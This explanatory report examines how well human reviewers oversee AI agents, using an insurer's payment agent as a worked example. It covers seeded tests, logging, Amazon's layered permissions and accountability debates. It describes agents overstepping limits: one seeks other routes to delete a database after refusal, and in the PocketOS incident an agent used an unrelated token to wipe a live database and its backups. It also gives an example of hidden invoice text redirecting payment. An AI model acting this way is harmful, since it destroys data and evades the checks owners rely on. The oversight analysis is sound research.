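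At these rates, clerks using the best display would stop 31 of the 41 harmful actions among the insurer's 600 requests, instead of 18. They would also refuse about 79 legitimate requests instead of 47, and spend five and a half hours reading instead of under three. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so clerks who rarely see a bad payment would probably catch fewer.

A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new screen showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

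Another approach is to have the AI give no answer when it is unsure. The title of a 2025 paper summarizes a test of this in medicine: *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. If Textract left doubtful fields blank, the clerk could not copy its guess, but she might miss something the guess would have shown her.

### Judging first and adding reviewers

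People can also decide before they see the AI's answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Automation bias, meaning a switch to wrong advice, occurred at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so these low rates do not show how much judging first helped.

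Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the insurer combines the answers. In the blood-cell experiment, a majority vote made matters worse when 10% of cells were cancerous. If each reviewer catches a share *c* of errors independently, the majority of three catches

*c*³ + 3*c*²(1 − *c*).

This is lower than *c* whenever *c* is below one half. At the experiment's catch rate of 48.9%, it is 48.4%, and adding more voters lowers it further.

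The insurer would do better to hold a payment if either of two clerks refuses it. Together they would catch 1 − (1 − *c*)² of the errors, or 74% at the same catch rate. If each clerk caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, two would catch 25%. These are upper estimates, because clerks with the same screen and workload tend to miss the same errors. Wrong refusals would also nearly double. The benefit of this rule is calculated rather than tested, because Epping and colleagues tested only ways of combining everyone's answers.

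One experiment tested two ways of countering people's tendency to miss rare targets, with 290 participants on a platform where users compete to label medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Participants also saw practice images mixed in with these, and learned the right answer after labeling each one. When 50% of the practice cells were cancerous rather than 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

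The other method was to ask how likely a cell was to be cancerous, rather than for a yes or no. The researchers combined nine people's answers and used the practice images to correct for the group's habit of guessing too low. When 20% of the practice cells were cancerous, this reduced misses from 28% under a majority vote to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The insurer could ask its clerks how likely a payment is to be wrong, but it would need cases with known answers to make the same correction, and it could hardly afford nine clerks for every claim.

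## Testing whether a review step works

The insurer can work out its clerks' catch rate only if it knows which of the requests they saw were bad. Its approval log doesn't show this, because a bad request that a clerk approved looks the same as a good one. The insurer can instead run a seeded test, in which it places known bad requests among the real ones and counts how many the clerks stop. It also has to count the good requests they refuse, since a clerk who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate.

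### What an approval rate can reveal

A 98% approval rate is exactly right if 2% of requests are bad and those are the ones a clerk refuses, but a clerk who refuses 2% at random has the same rate. In general, the share of requests a clerk refuses is

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

where *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* is her catch rate and *f* is the share of good requests she wrongly refuses. Between those two extremes, a clerk who refuses 2% of all requests when *p* is 2% may have caught half of the bad ones and refused about 1% of the good ones.

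But an approval rate can expose a failure. If a clerk approves 1,000 requests in a row and 2% of requests are bad, she has probably let through about 20 bad ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing how often people overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. On this view, someone who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The insurer needs to measure the machine's error rate separately, for example by having an experienced assessor recheck a random sample of requests.

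Financial auditors have a similar problem when a manager signs off on a monthly report. The PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies, wrote in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2013) that a signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. Auditors also cannot conclude that the review works just because they found no errors in the accounts. For the insurer, a month without complaints could mean that the clerks review requests well, that few requests were bad, or that nobody has noticed the bad payments yet.

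### A test with 60 bad claims

In this hypothetical test, the insurer's fraud team writes 60 bad payment requests and adds three a day to the clerks' queue for 20 working days. Each request has a flaw that a clerk could find from the evidence she has. The clerks already get 600 requests a day, so three more hardly change how common bad ones are. If the team added all 60 in one morning, the clerks would probably catch a larger share than usual, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

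The clerks stop 45 of the 60, a catch rate of 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could be some way off. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range as

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *q* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the range is about 63% to 84%. If the real harmful requests are about as hard to spot, the clerks stop between 26 and 35 of the 41 they see each day.

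Even a perfect score of 60 out of 60 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%, or two harmful payments a day, because clerks who miss 5% of such claims still have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the clerks would need a perfect score on about 300 claims.

A test of this size is also a poor way to rank clerks. If each of the two clerks sees 30 of the claims, one might stop 24 and the other 21, but two equally good clerks would differ by at least three claims almost half the time. Comparing one year with the next also requires a larger test. The insurer would need about 150 seeded claims in each year's test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%.

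The 75% also depends on which claims the fraud team chose to write.

| Flaw in the seeded claim (invented figures) | Seeded | Stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount differs from the invoice | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| The account does not belong to the garage | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| A required document is missing | 20 | 8 | 40% |

If 80% of real bad claims lacked a document and the other two flaws made up 10% each, the clerks' catch rate on real claims would be only about 50%. The insurer should therefore report a rate for each flaw and weight the rates by its best estimate of how common each flaw is. Frauds it discovered late are good models for seeded claims, but they leave out the kinds it has never discovered.

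The test should include cases with missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Human reviewers may have other weaknesses, but a claims clerk can also fail to notice that a document is missing. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

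To measure false alarms, the insurer can add good claims written by the same team. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends such matched controls for tests of automated checkers, and they would work for clerks too. If the clerks refuse 6 of 60 good claims, their measured wrong-refusal rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between about 5% and 20%. At 10%, they would wrongly hold up about 56 of the 559 legitimate payment requests in a day's queue. They would also stop about 31 harmful ones, so nearly two out of three refusals would be mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, says that the risks oversight should reduce include those introduced by human intervention.

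The controls have a second use. If the clerks refuse the controls far more often than real good claims, they may have noticed that the fraud team's claims look artificial. In that case the 75% is probably too high as well.

### Time per decision

Short review times can show that a clerk did not do the review. If it takes at least 20 seconds to compare an invoice with a payment request, a clerk who approves a request in three seconds has not compared them. Long times are harder to interpret, because the clerk may have been reading carefully, looking for a lost password or talking to a colleague.

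The insurer should look at the spread of review times. A clerk who spends three seconds on half of the claims she reviews and three minutes on the rest averages about 90 seconds, the time the insurer allows for each. She may be sensibly giving difficult claims more time, or she may be reading only the claims that a manager is likely to ask about. Seeded claims of both kinds would help the insurer tell which she is doing.

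*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests comparing the time a review typically takes with the time available, and monitoring the length of the queue. If competent reviewers need more time than they have, the paper suggests removing the action from the approval queue and letting the machine act within limits set by a person. It predicts that, when volumes are high, checking a sample of these actions afterwards would catch more errors than approving each one beforehand. This is a hypothesis, as the paper reports no experiment.

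### Agreement between reviewers

The insurer can also give the same requests to two clerks who cannot see each other's answers. The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading when refusals are rare. Two clerks who each refuse 5% of requests at random will agree on 90.5% of them, simply because both approve nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

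Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If two reviewers each refuse 50 of 1,000 requests, and 30 of the requests they refuse are the same, they agree on 960 requests, but kappa is only 0.58.

If two clerks often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong or the instructions are unclear. They can also agree and both be wrong, since neither will notice a false account number if the screen leaves it out. An outside check is more informative. In the PCAOB's example of testing a manager's review, the auditor takes the information the reviewer used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. A senior assessor at the insurer could do the same with a sample of claims.

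Disagreements can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both clerks missed. In the example, the two clerks refused 70 different requests between them. If an investigator confirms that all 70 were bad, and if the clerks' misses are independent, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 30, or about 83 bad requests, including 13 that neither clerk caught. The real number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

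### Whether a refusal stops the payment

A refusal only helps if it stops the payment. Suppose five of the 45 claims refused in the seeded test would still have been paid, three because the agent resubmitted them to another clerk and two because the payment software had a fault. The clerks' catch rate is still 75%, but the whole review step stopped only 40 of 60 claims, or 67%. To detect such failures, the insurer has to trace each refused request to the last program before the bank. For real claims, it can compare its list of refusals with its bank statements and look for later payments on the same claim or to the same account.

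When a person supervises a running system, the time it takes to stop the system also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this delay into the time until a monitor raises an alert, the time until a person looks at it, and the time until the problem is fixed. It cites an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that measured only how quickly someone began the review would have missed that last delay. An insurer whose supervisor can freeze the payment account should practise freezing it and time how long payments take to stop.

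*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests further evidence: the quality of reviewers' overrides, how often they escalate cases, near-miss reports, and later checks on whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. A near miss at the insurer might be a payment that a clerk approved but the bank rejected because the account was closed. Without a report, nobody would ask why the clerk approved it.

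### What the logs record

Cloud services record much of what happened during a review but not whether the reviewer was right. According to AWS's *Amazon A2I Output Data*, A2I's records for document reviews include the reviewer's answer, Textract's original output and the reason the document went to a person. They can also include a reviewer ID, when the reviewer accepted and submitted the task, and how many seconds they actively worked on it. In AWS's example, the reviewer submits the task 43 seconds after accepting it, with 40.5 seconds of active work. If the reviewers are the customer's own employees, A2I can also link each ID to a named login, a feature that AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI enables quality control via metadata* (2020) announced.

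The insurer can use these records to calculate how often each clerk changed Textract's reading and how long she took. A2I records less about image reviews. When reviewers check pictures from Rekognition, AWS's image-recognition service, A2I stores only the labels they select. If a reviewer chooses "No content", A2I leaves that answer out.

A Step Functions workflow with an approval gate can send its history to AWS's log service once the customer turns logging on. AWS tells customers to add the reviewer's identity and reasons from their own approval application. Another AWS tool logs the agent's steps, so the insurer has to match records from these sources.

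| Measure | What AWS's services can record | What the insurer has to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The answer, or the result of the approval step | How many requests were really bad |
| Time per decision | Active seconds in A2I; start and end of the approval step in Step Functions | When the clerk opened the request and the invoice |
| Reviewer and reasons | A reviewer ID in A2I | Identity and reasons at approval gates |
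| Catch rate | Nothing | Seeded claims and their correct answers |
| Wrong refusals | Nothing | Good control claims and rechecks of refused ones |
| Agreement | Each reviewer's answer, if several do the same A2I task | A second, independent review |
| Whether a refusal held | Later steps by the workflow and the agent | Payment records from the bank |

An approval log can prove that someone using a clerk's login pressed "approve" at 14:02:07, but not that the clerk read the invoice. It can more easily prove that a review was worthless, for example because the payment went out at 14:01, before the approval, because the person who entered the claim also approved it, or because nobody opened the invoice. The last check works only if the insurer's application logs when clerks open documents.

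AWS's guidance on human approval includes no seeded test or target catch rate. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations in its *Human review* guidance to set a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable margin for their tests, and to log why reviewers override an AI. It would make sense for the insurer to choose its target before the test, because otherwise a manager who sees a result of 75% can easily decide that 75% is good enough.

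### When a review is worth its cost

Once the insurer has a catch rate, it can estimate whether a review pays for itself. If it ignores wrong refusals, the condition is

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*,

where *p* is the chance that an action is bad, *c* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss that a successful refusal prevents and *r* is the cost of one review. Take a catch rate of 0.6, a loss of $10,000 and a review cost of $1.50, which buys 90 seconds of a clerk's time at $60 an hour. If one action in 200 is bad (*p* = 0.5%), each review prevents an average loss of $30 and is well worth $1.50. If one in 10,000 is bad (*p* = 0.01%), it prevents only $0.60 and costs more than it saves.

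The two sides are equal when one action in 4,000 is bad. A catch rate of 0.75 would move that point only to one in 5,000. The insurer could easily be wrong about *p* by a factor of ten, so a better estimate of how many actions are bad may help this decision more than a larger seeded test.

If the clerks wrongly refuse 10% of good requests and each mistake costs the insurer $20 in phone calls and extra work, this adds almost $2 to the cost of a review and raises the break-even point to about one bad action in 1,700. The formula also assumes a fixed catch rate, although a longer queue may tire the clerks and lower the rate for every request. It also uses an average loss of $10,000, which doesn't show whether a very rare loss could ruin the company.

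The test's largest omission is harm to people whose losses the insurer does not pay for. Suppose the agent misreads the repair bill of $1,480 as $148. The owner of the scraped car is short by $1,332, and the insurer gains that amount unless the owner complains. In the insurer's accounts, *L* is negative, so by this test the insurer should *not* check for underpayments. The test also leaves out some of the harm from wrong refusals, because the $20 covers the insurer's phone calls but not the week in which the owner cannot drive to work.

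The insurer should include other people's losses on both sides of the calculation. But some of those losses are hard to price, and the calculation can't determine how much harm to strangers is acceptable to save $1.50. When a decision could make someone lose their home or medical treatment, a review may be justified even if it costs more than it saves.

### Tests of real reviewers

Few results have been published from review steps in actual use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field made up mostly of conceptual papers and controlled studies of artificial tasks, where research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose planting flaws in AI companies' internal agent activity and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has already tested monitors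 at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. The 1,053 hired testers in Anthropic's experiment had a different task, approving an agent's commands one by one.

Airport security has a longer record of such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' real bags to see whether screeners notice them. It also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. The GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the office that audits US federal agencies, found serious problems with both kinds of test. Airports had sent in incomplete results from the projected images in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and the TSA had not analysed the results nationally. In 2015, the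 TSA concluded that earlier results from one of its two undercover programmes were unreliable and had probably overstated how well screeners performed. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests.

The GAO did not publish the screeners' scores, because the data were sensitive, classified or unreliable. The public can therefore learn from this audit how a seeded test can fail, but not how many weapons the screeners missed.

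The TSA also struggled to act on its results. At first it did not track whether airports made the improvements its undercover tests led to, though it later began to. In a follow-up, the GAO observed 26 undercover tests. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the testing had improved but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses the tests found had not fully worked.

After analysing several months of projected images, the TSA decided in 2017 that the images kept screeners alert but were of little use for designing training because they appeared at random. If seeded cases keep people alert, they also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. An insurer that scores 75% during a test and then stops seeding claims may then have a lower catch rate than the one it reported.

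According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably relying on AI decisions in recruitment without meaningful human involvement. These conversations did not measure how often reviewers catch planted errors.

### Problems with seeded claims

A seeded claim must look real to the clerk without causing a real payment. If the insurer removes it as soon as she answers, it learns nothing about whether a refusal stops the payment. It is better to let the claim go as far as the last program before the bank and discard it there. The insurer also has to use invented customers and delete the claims afterwards, or a real driver's record could show an accident that never happened. If a suspicious clerk phones the garage, as she should, someone on the fraud team has to answer.

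Clerks also talk to each other, and anyone who learns the test cases can prepare for them, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly. Pistillo and colleagues write that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. The 75% is therefore more likely to overstate than understate detection on ordinary days.

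At 90 seconds each, the 60 bad claims and 60 good ones take up only three hours of the clerks' time over a month. But real claimants wait a little longer while clerks read fictitious claims, and a hospital or a benefits office would have to take that delay more seriously than a motor insurer would.

These tests deceive staff, so the insurer can tell its clerks that it runs them without saying when. This may make the clerks more alert than usual, but it is fairer, and they would probably find out anyway. The ICO lists a more aggressive option called mystery shopping, in which the organisation gives deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. On a real claim, this could lead a clerk to abandon a correct refusal, so the insurer should try it only on seeded claims.

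How managers use the scores matters most to the clerks. If a clerk's bonus depends on catching seeded claims, her safest course is to refuse anything slightly odd, including some drivers' genuine claims. A low score may also have little to do with how well she works. If the screen hides the account number, every clerk will miss a false one, and the insurer should fix the screen before discussing anyone's performance.

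## The cloud providers' alternative: accountable owners and restricted agents

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies put too much faith in people who approve what AI agents do. In an interview with the technology site The Register in June 2026, he proposed that whoever deploys an agent should answer for everything it does, and that software should limit what it can do. If the insurer followed this advice, its clerks would need to approve far fewer payments, and the safety of the rest would depend on the software's limits and on the manager responsible for the agent.

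Brandwine would keep some human oversight. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports that Amazon is moving away from human approval because it works poorly at high speed. According to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, Amazon would keep human approval where it is absolutely necessary. In its own guidance, AWS still tells customers to require approval for payments.

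### Brandwine's argument

Put in order, his remarks make an argument in five steps:

1. People are inconsistent, so a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".
2. Repetition makes them worse. Someone who keeps approving an agent's actions does a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and before long a poor one.
3. A refusal may not stop an agent, because it may look for another way to reach the same goal.
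4. People fear losing their jobs or going to prison, but agents fear nothing of the kind.
5. Responsibility should therefore stay with the person who deployed the agent, even for steps that person never approved, and automatic limits should replace most approvals.

Good evidence, including Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, supports the claims about people. Brandwine explains the decline in attention as "normalisation of deviance", an idea from safety research that he has spoken about since 2017. People take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. His example is a nurse in an emergency department who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms she responds to fewer, and one day she misses a real emergency.

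*The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a case where this happened. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, often stopped with an error message, and operators had to press "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. Its software had serious flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

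But the operators also had little information, because the machine explained its errors poorly. Clearer messages might have saved some of those patients even if the operators were just as tired. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with Brandwine that people supervise agents badly but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They blame the design of the agents, and want developers to treat the needs of human overseers as at least as important as the agents' capabilities. Their position paper outlines remedies but doesn't show that they would work at the speeds Brandwine has in mind.

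Poor approvals also don't show that an accountable owner would do better, because owners can drift into shortcuts too. Suppose the insurer's claims manager raises the agent's payment limit from 2,000 to 5,000 to clear a backlog, and nothing goes wrong. She will probably find it easier to raise it to 10,000 next time.

Brandwine describes an agent that has to upgrade a database and becomes fixed on deleting and recreating it, though nobody has attacked the agent or hidden instructions in its files. If the software refuses permission to delete the database, the agent looks for another way to get the same result. A clerk who rejects a tool call may therefore have stopped only the agent's first attempt.

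### How the limits work

Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. When an agent working for Brandwine changes something, the log entry reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" rather than "Eric did this". Investigators can then distinguish his actions from his agent's and still trace the agent to him.

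Amazon then limits the agent in three layers, which Bai (2026), in *Amazon*, also describes. Fixed bans rule out certain destructive actions altogether. A maximum set of permissions covers everything the agent may ever do. Narrower permissions, which software generates for each task, cover what it may do now. If *B* is the set of banned actions, *M* the maximum set and *T* the set for the present task, the agent may take only the actions in

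(*M* ∩ *T*) \ *B*,

that is, actions that both sets allow and no ban excludes.

For the insurer's claims agent, the arrangement might look like this:

- **Identity.** The agent has its own login. When it pays for the scraped car, the log records that the claims agent paid 1,480 on behalf of the claims manager.
- **Fixed bans.** The agent can never delete a claim, change a garage's bank account number or run system commands.
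- **Maximum permissions.** It can read policies and claims, email drivers, and pay garages on the insurer's list up to 5,000.
- **Permissions for this task.** It can read this driver's policy and make one payment on this claim, to the account on file for this garage, up to 1,480. The permission ends when the claim closes.

The limits in the last layer are only as reliable as the information used to set them. If the software takes the figure of 1,480 from an invoice that the driver has inflated by 500, the limit will include the extra 500. A figure from a separate source, such as an assessor's estimate, would give better protection. For the same reason, a language model that has read the invoice should not write the permission.

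| What happens (invented cases) | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the invoice tells the agent to pay another account | Blocked | The task permission covers only the garage's account on file |
| The agent tries to delete a duplicate claim | Blocked | A fixed ban covers all deletions |
| The agent tries to pay the same bill twice | Second payment blocked | The task permission covers one payment |
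| The driver has added 500 to the bill | Paid in full | The limit came from the same invoice |
| The invoice is for a van, but the claim concerns a hatchback | Paid | The account and the amount are within the limits |
| The agent reads 1,480 as 148 | Underpaid | The limit is a maximum |

The software also needs to tell the agent why it refused an action. Suppose a genuine bill comes to 6,200, which is more than the agent may ever pay. If the agent receives only "permission denied", it might try to split the bill into two payments. If the message explains that an assessor must inspect any car with a bill above 5,000, the agent can refer the claim to an assessor. Brandwine says that such explanations, together with a warning in the agent's original instructions, brought "dramatically better results", but The Next Web gives no figures. The language model may ignore an explanation, so the software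 must still enforce the limit.

Giving an agent its own identity does little if it can use someone else's credentials. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a test environment. The agent had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours later.

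The agent behaved much as Brandwine describes, and a rule that applied only to its own login would not have stopped it. If the insurer leaves its finance department's password in a folder that the claims agent can read, the agent may be able to use it to exceed its limit of 5,000. The log could also record the wrong party, because the bank would see a payment by the finance department.

Brandwine admits that people at Amazon disagree about how large the maximum set of permissions should be. Employees want broad permissions because these make an agent more useful, while security teams want narrow ones. According to Bai, Brandwine says the size should depend on the person's role and on how much risk the company will accept. The insurer's claims manager would face pressure for broad permissions from colleagues who want claims paid faster.

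### Whether Google, Microsoft and IBM agree

The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026) goes further and describes four companies "reaching the same position in the same month". But Google's statement came in April and Brandwine's in June, and the four companies were talking about different things.

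Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said the industry's defence against cyberattacks had moved from being led by people, to having a human in the loop, to "an AI-led defence strategy that's overseen by humans". He expects a fleet of agents to do much of the routine security work at machine speed while people supervise. This is a human on the loop, and speed is a good reason for it, because an attacker will not wait while an analyst reads an approval request. The same reasoning would support letting the insurer's agent freeze a suspicious account at once, but it gives little support for letting the agent pay a garage without approval, because the garage can usually wait an hour for its money.

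In an essay on business strategy of 14 June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies in every sector could lose value to a few AI models. The essay is titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. His remedy is a learning loop in which a company turns its own knowledge and judgement into AI systems that improve with use. He also wants companies to run private tests of whether a model is getting better at their own work, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"*.

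The contrast between this loop and "inserting a human checkpoint at every step" appears to be The Next Web's own. Nadella's "loop" is about how a system learns, and a company could have one with or without approval gates. The insurer's system might even learn from the clerks' corrections. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella pitches new AI framework* quotes him as writing that "without human direction, you have compute running in circles", which is not an argument against human involvement.

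Jared Spataro, another Microsoft executive, has come closer to Brandwine's idea. In a 2025 blog post, he predicted the rise of the "agent boss", an employee who manages agents, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

IBM's position is less clear. The Next Web reports that IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". In Clubic's milder account, IBM wants people to be accountable throughout but doesn't ask for a human in the loop at every action. However, IBM's *AI decision-making* advises that "businesses are best served by keeping humans in the loop", whether through approval before the AI acts or an occasional check afterwards. Naveen Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, also co-wrote a post for the security company Yubico that calls the human-in-the-loop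 model "a powerful new architecture for trusted AI".

IBM's writers do agree with Brandwine that software cannot take the blame. In IBM's *The ethicist’s rule*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on responsible AI, says "the only accountable entity is the human being". Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, lists questions a company should be able to answer about an agent's work. They include who authorised the transaction, which people own the process and, "if required, provided runtime consent", and whether the agent lost its privileges afterwards. On this view, a payment can have both an accountable owner and a clerk who approved it.

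| Company | Subject of the statement | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Agents that employees deploy at work | Answer for their agents and approve few actions |
| Google Cloud | Defence against cyberattacks | Supervise a fleet of agents |
| Microsoft | How companies keep the value of their knowledge | Direct the AI and supply expertise |
| IBM | Accountability for AI in general | Answer for the result, and sometimes approve actions |

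All four see a continuing role for people. Of the statements the press grouped together, only Brandwine's describes a replacement for routine approval that the insurer could apply to its payment agent.

### An owner who cannot intervene

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the rest of the car. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (Pan, 2026) describes how this tends to happen with AI. One team or vendor designs the system, executives approve it and front-line workers use it. When something goes wrong, managers blame the workers for not supervising it properly.

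An approval gate can easily create such a person. The clerk in the first section could only correct the amount on an invoice, so her name was on a payment she would have refused. Brandwine's proposal might help her by moving responsibility to somebody with more power. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) similarly argues that legal liability should move from the people in the loop to those outside it, because a person in the loop cannot make up for poor design.

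Whether the shift helps depends on whom the insurer treats as the owner. The claims manager chose the agent, the IT department wrote the bans, and a clerk may start each task by opening a claim. If the log records every payment as "on behalf of" that clerk, she will be held responsible for limits she did not set and cannot change. That would leave her worse off than a reviewer, who at least sees the payment before it goes out.

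Senior people can end up in this position too. In a survey by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said they have to answer for AI systems they do not fully control. The insurer's claims manager could say the same, because she cannot inspect the model AWS runs.

Defenders of ownership reply that owners need authority as well as the title. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says of any important AI workflow, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running". The article adds that the named owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. Donna Wilczek of Basware, another software company, says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She would hold executives responsible for the role they gave the agent, and reviewers only for decisions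 they could really make.

Before naming the claims manager as the agent's owner, the insurer can check whether she is able to suspend the agent immediately without asking anyone, lower the payment limit herself, and see what the agent has paid that day. If she has to send a request to the IT department and wait a week, she lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and her name is in the log mainly so that she can be blamed.

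She also needs to hear about mistakes, and the insurer's random samples and seeded tests would be as useful for that as for measuring clerks.

Chains of agents make ownership harder to trace. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs, by holding owners responsible for harm and regulating dangerous animals more closely. But Weinstock points out that an agent may divide a task among thousands of others, making it hard for a human to reconstruct who decided what. Giving each agent a separate identity helps only if its log also records which agent assigned it the work, so that the records lead back to a person.

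### Permitted but wrong

Permissions limit the kinds of action an agent may take, but an action they allow may still not make sense in a particular case. SiliconANGLE describes such an action as "authorized but not appropriate". For example, the invoice for the van is within every limit, but a clerk who compared it with the policy might refuse to pay it.

How much this matters depends on what share of harmful actions break a rule. Suppose that 24 of the 41 harmful requests that reach the clerks each day break one of the new limits and 17 do not. The table compares clerks who catch 13.6% of harmful requests, like Anthropic's testers, with clerks who catch 75%, as in the seeded test. It assumes that harmful requests within the limits are no harder to judge than those that break them, which probably overstates how many the clerks would catch.

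| Harmful requests stopped, out of 41 (invented split) | Poor clerks (13.6%) | Good clerks (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 6 | 31 |
| Limits alone | 24 | 24 |
| Limits and clerks | 26 | 37 |

Brandwine is right if the clerks are poor, because the limits stop four times as many harmful requests as the clerks do, and adding the clerks stops only about two more. If the clerks are good, the limits alone stop fewer harmful requests than the clerks alone, and removing the clerks would let 13 more through each day. An insurer can't know which case applies to it without measuring its clerks' catch rate.

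Brandwine could reply that a company can turn many wrong actions into forbidden ones. If the insurer's software compares the registration number on the invoice with the one on the policy, it will block the payment for the van every time, including on Friday afternoons. Spending a programmer's week on this check would be more useful than reminding clerks again to stay alert. But like the business rules for claim forms, such checks miss errors that nobody anticipated, and each added rule will also block some genuine claims, such as one where the garage mistyped the registration number.

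He does not claim to have solved the problem. The Next Web does not describe any of Amazon's layers as foolproof, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We may be flying blind’* that AWS is still looking for ways to stop agents from straying from their tasks.

### Who gains from fewer pauses

Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* lists agents that Amazon sells, including ones for software development and security, and an AI recruiter that interviews job applicants by voice "with no human in the loop". If such agents rarely stop to wait for a person, customers will get more work out of them and probably pay for more computing.

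The other companies have interests of their own. DeSouza is also president of Google Cloud's security products, and Ojha points out in *Satya's Convenient Truth* that Microsoft owns the places where employees work, data is stored and agents are supposed to operate under supervision. The market for products that restrict agents is also growing. CXM reports that the password company 1Password is buying Apono, which manages access permissions, for an estimated $250 million to $300 million.

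Brandwine could still be right. Ojha thinks Nadella is probably right despite his commercial interest, and much of the evidence that people review badly comes from researchers who don't sell agents. AWS also sells software for approval gates, so it can earn money from customers who ignore Brandwine's advice. Amazon runs these agents on its own systems too, so it bears the consequences of their mistakes. Brandwine describes the choice as balancing "the risk of using untried, untested software against the risk of falling behind".

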